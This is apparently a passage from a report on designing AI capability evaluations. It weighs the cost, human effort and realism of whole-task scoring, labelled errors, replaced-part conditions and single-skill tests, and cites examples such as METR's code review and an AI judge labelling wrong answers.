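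One very low component score can be reassuring if the step is essential and the score is free of confounds, because it limits how often a single attempt at the whole task can succeed. But a person might do that step for the model, or the model might complete the task without it or try again after failing. Anyone who relies on one low component score therefore has to explain why none of these would work.

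### What each design costs

The table compares the main costs of five designs. "Realism" means how closely the test resembles actual use.

| Design | Runs for each model | Human work | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, one score | One for each item | Writing tasks and a scorer that covers the whole job | High |
| Whole task, reported by type | One for each item, but enough items of every type | Sorting the tasks | High |
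| Whole task, labelled errors | One for each item | Labelling failures and checking the labels | High |
| Whole task, parts replaced | One for each item in every condition | Preparing gold evidence or other replacements | Lower when a part is replaced |
| Single-skill tests | One for each item, usually short | Writing items that isolate each skill | Often low |

Testing every combination of replaced parts quickly becomes expensive, because two parts need four conditions, three need eight and four need 16. A tester can save money by using a random sample of the items, but the margins of error will be wider. Running the conditions only on failed items is cheaper still, but it can't show whether a replacement causes new failures on items the model used to pass.

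Human review can cost more than running the models. METR needed paid maintainers to read hundreds of code changes, which a benchmark cannot repeat for every new model. Automated tests are almost free to reuse, which is one reason benchmarks rely on them despite what they leave out. A tester could have people review a small sample for each new model to estimate how far the automated score overstates the result.

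Single-skill items take a lot of effort to write. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 complete groups of questions and had four people try the main question in each. They dropped 64 groups because too few people could answer, and another 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong stored answers or variants that changed the task, which left 136 groups.

Labelling is cheaper when an AI model does it. The judge in that study made 1,492 assessments to cover 5,552 wrong answers. People could check a random sample of those labels, and an experiment could then test only the most common cause. This would cost much less than running every combination of conditions. For Humanity's First Exam, it would mean writing descriptions for some of the pictures and leaving the rest of the benchmark unchanged.
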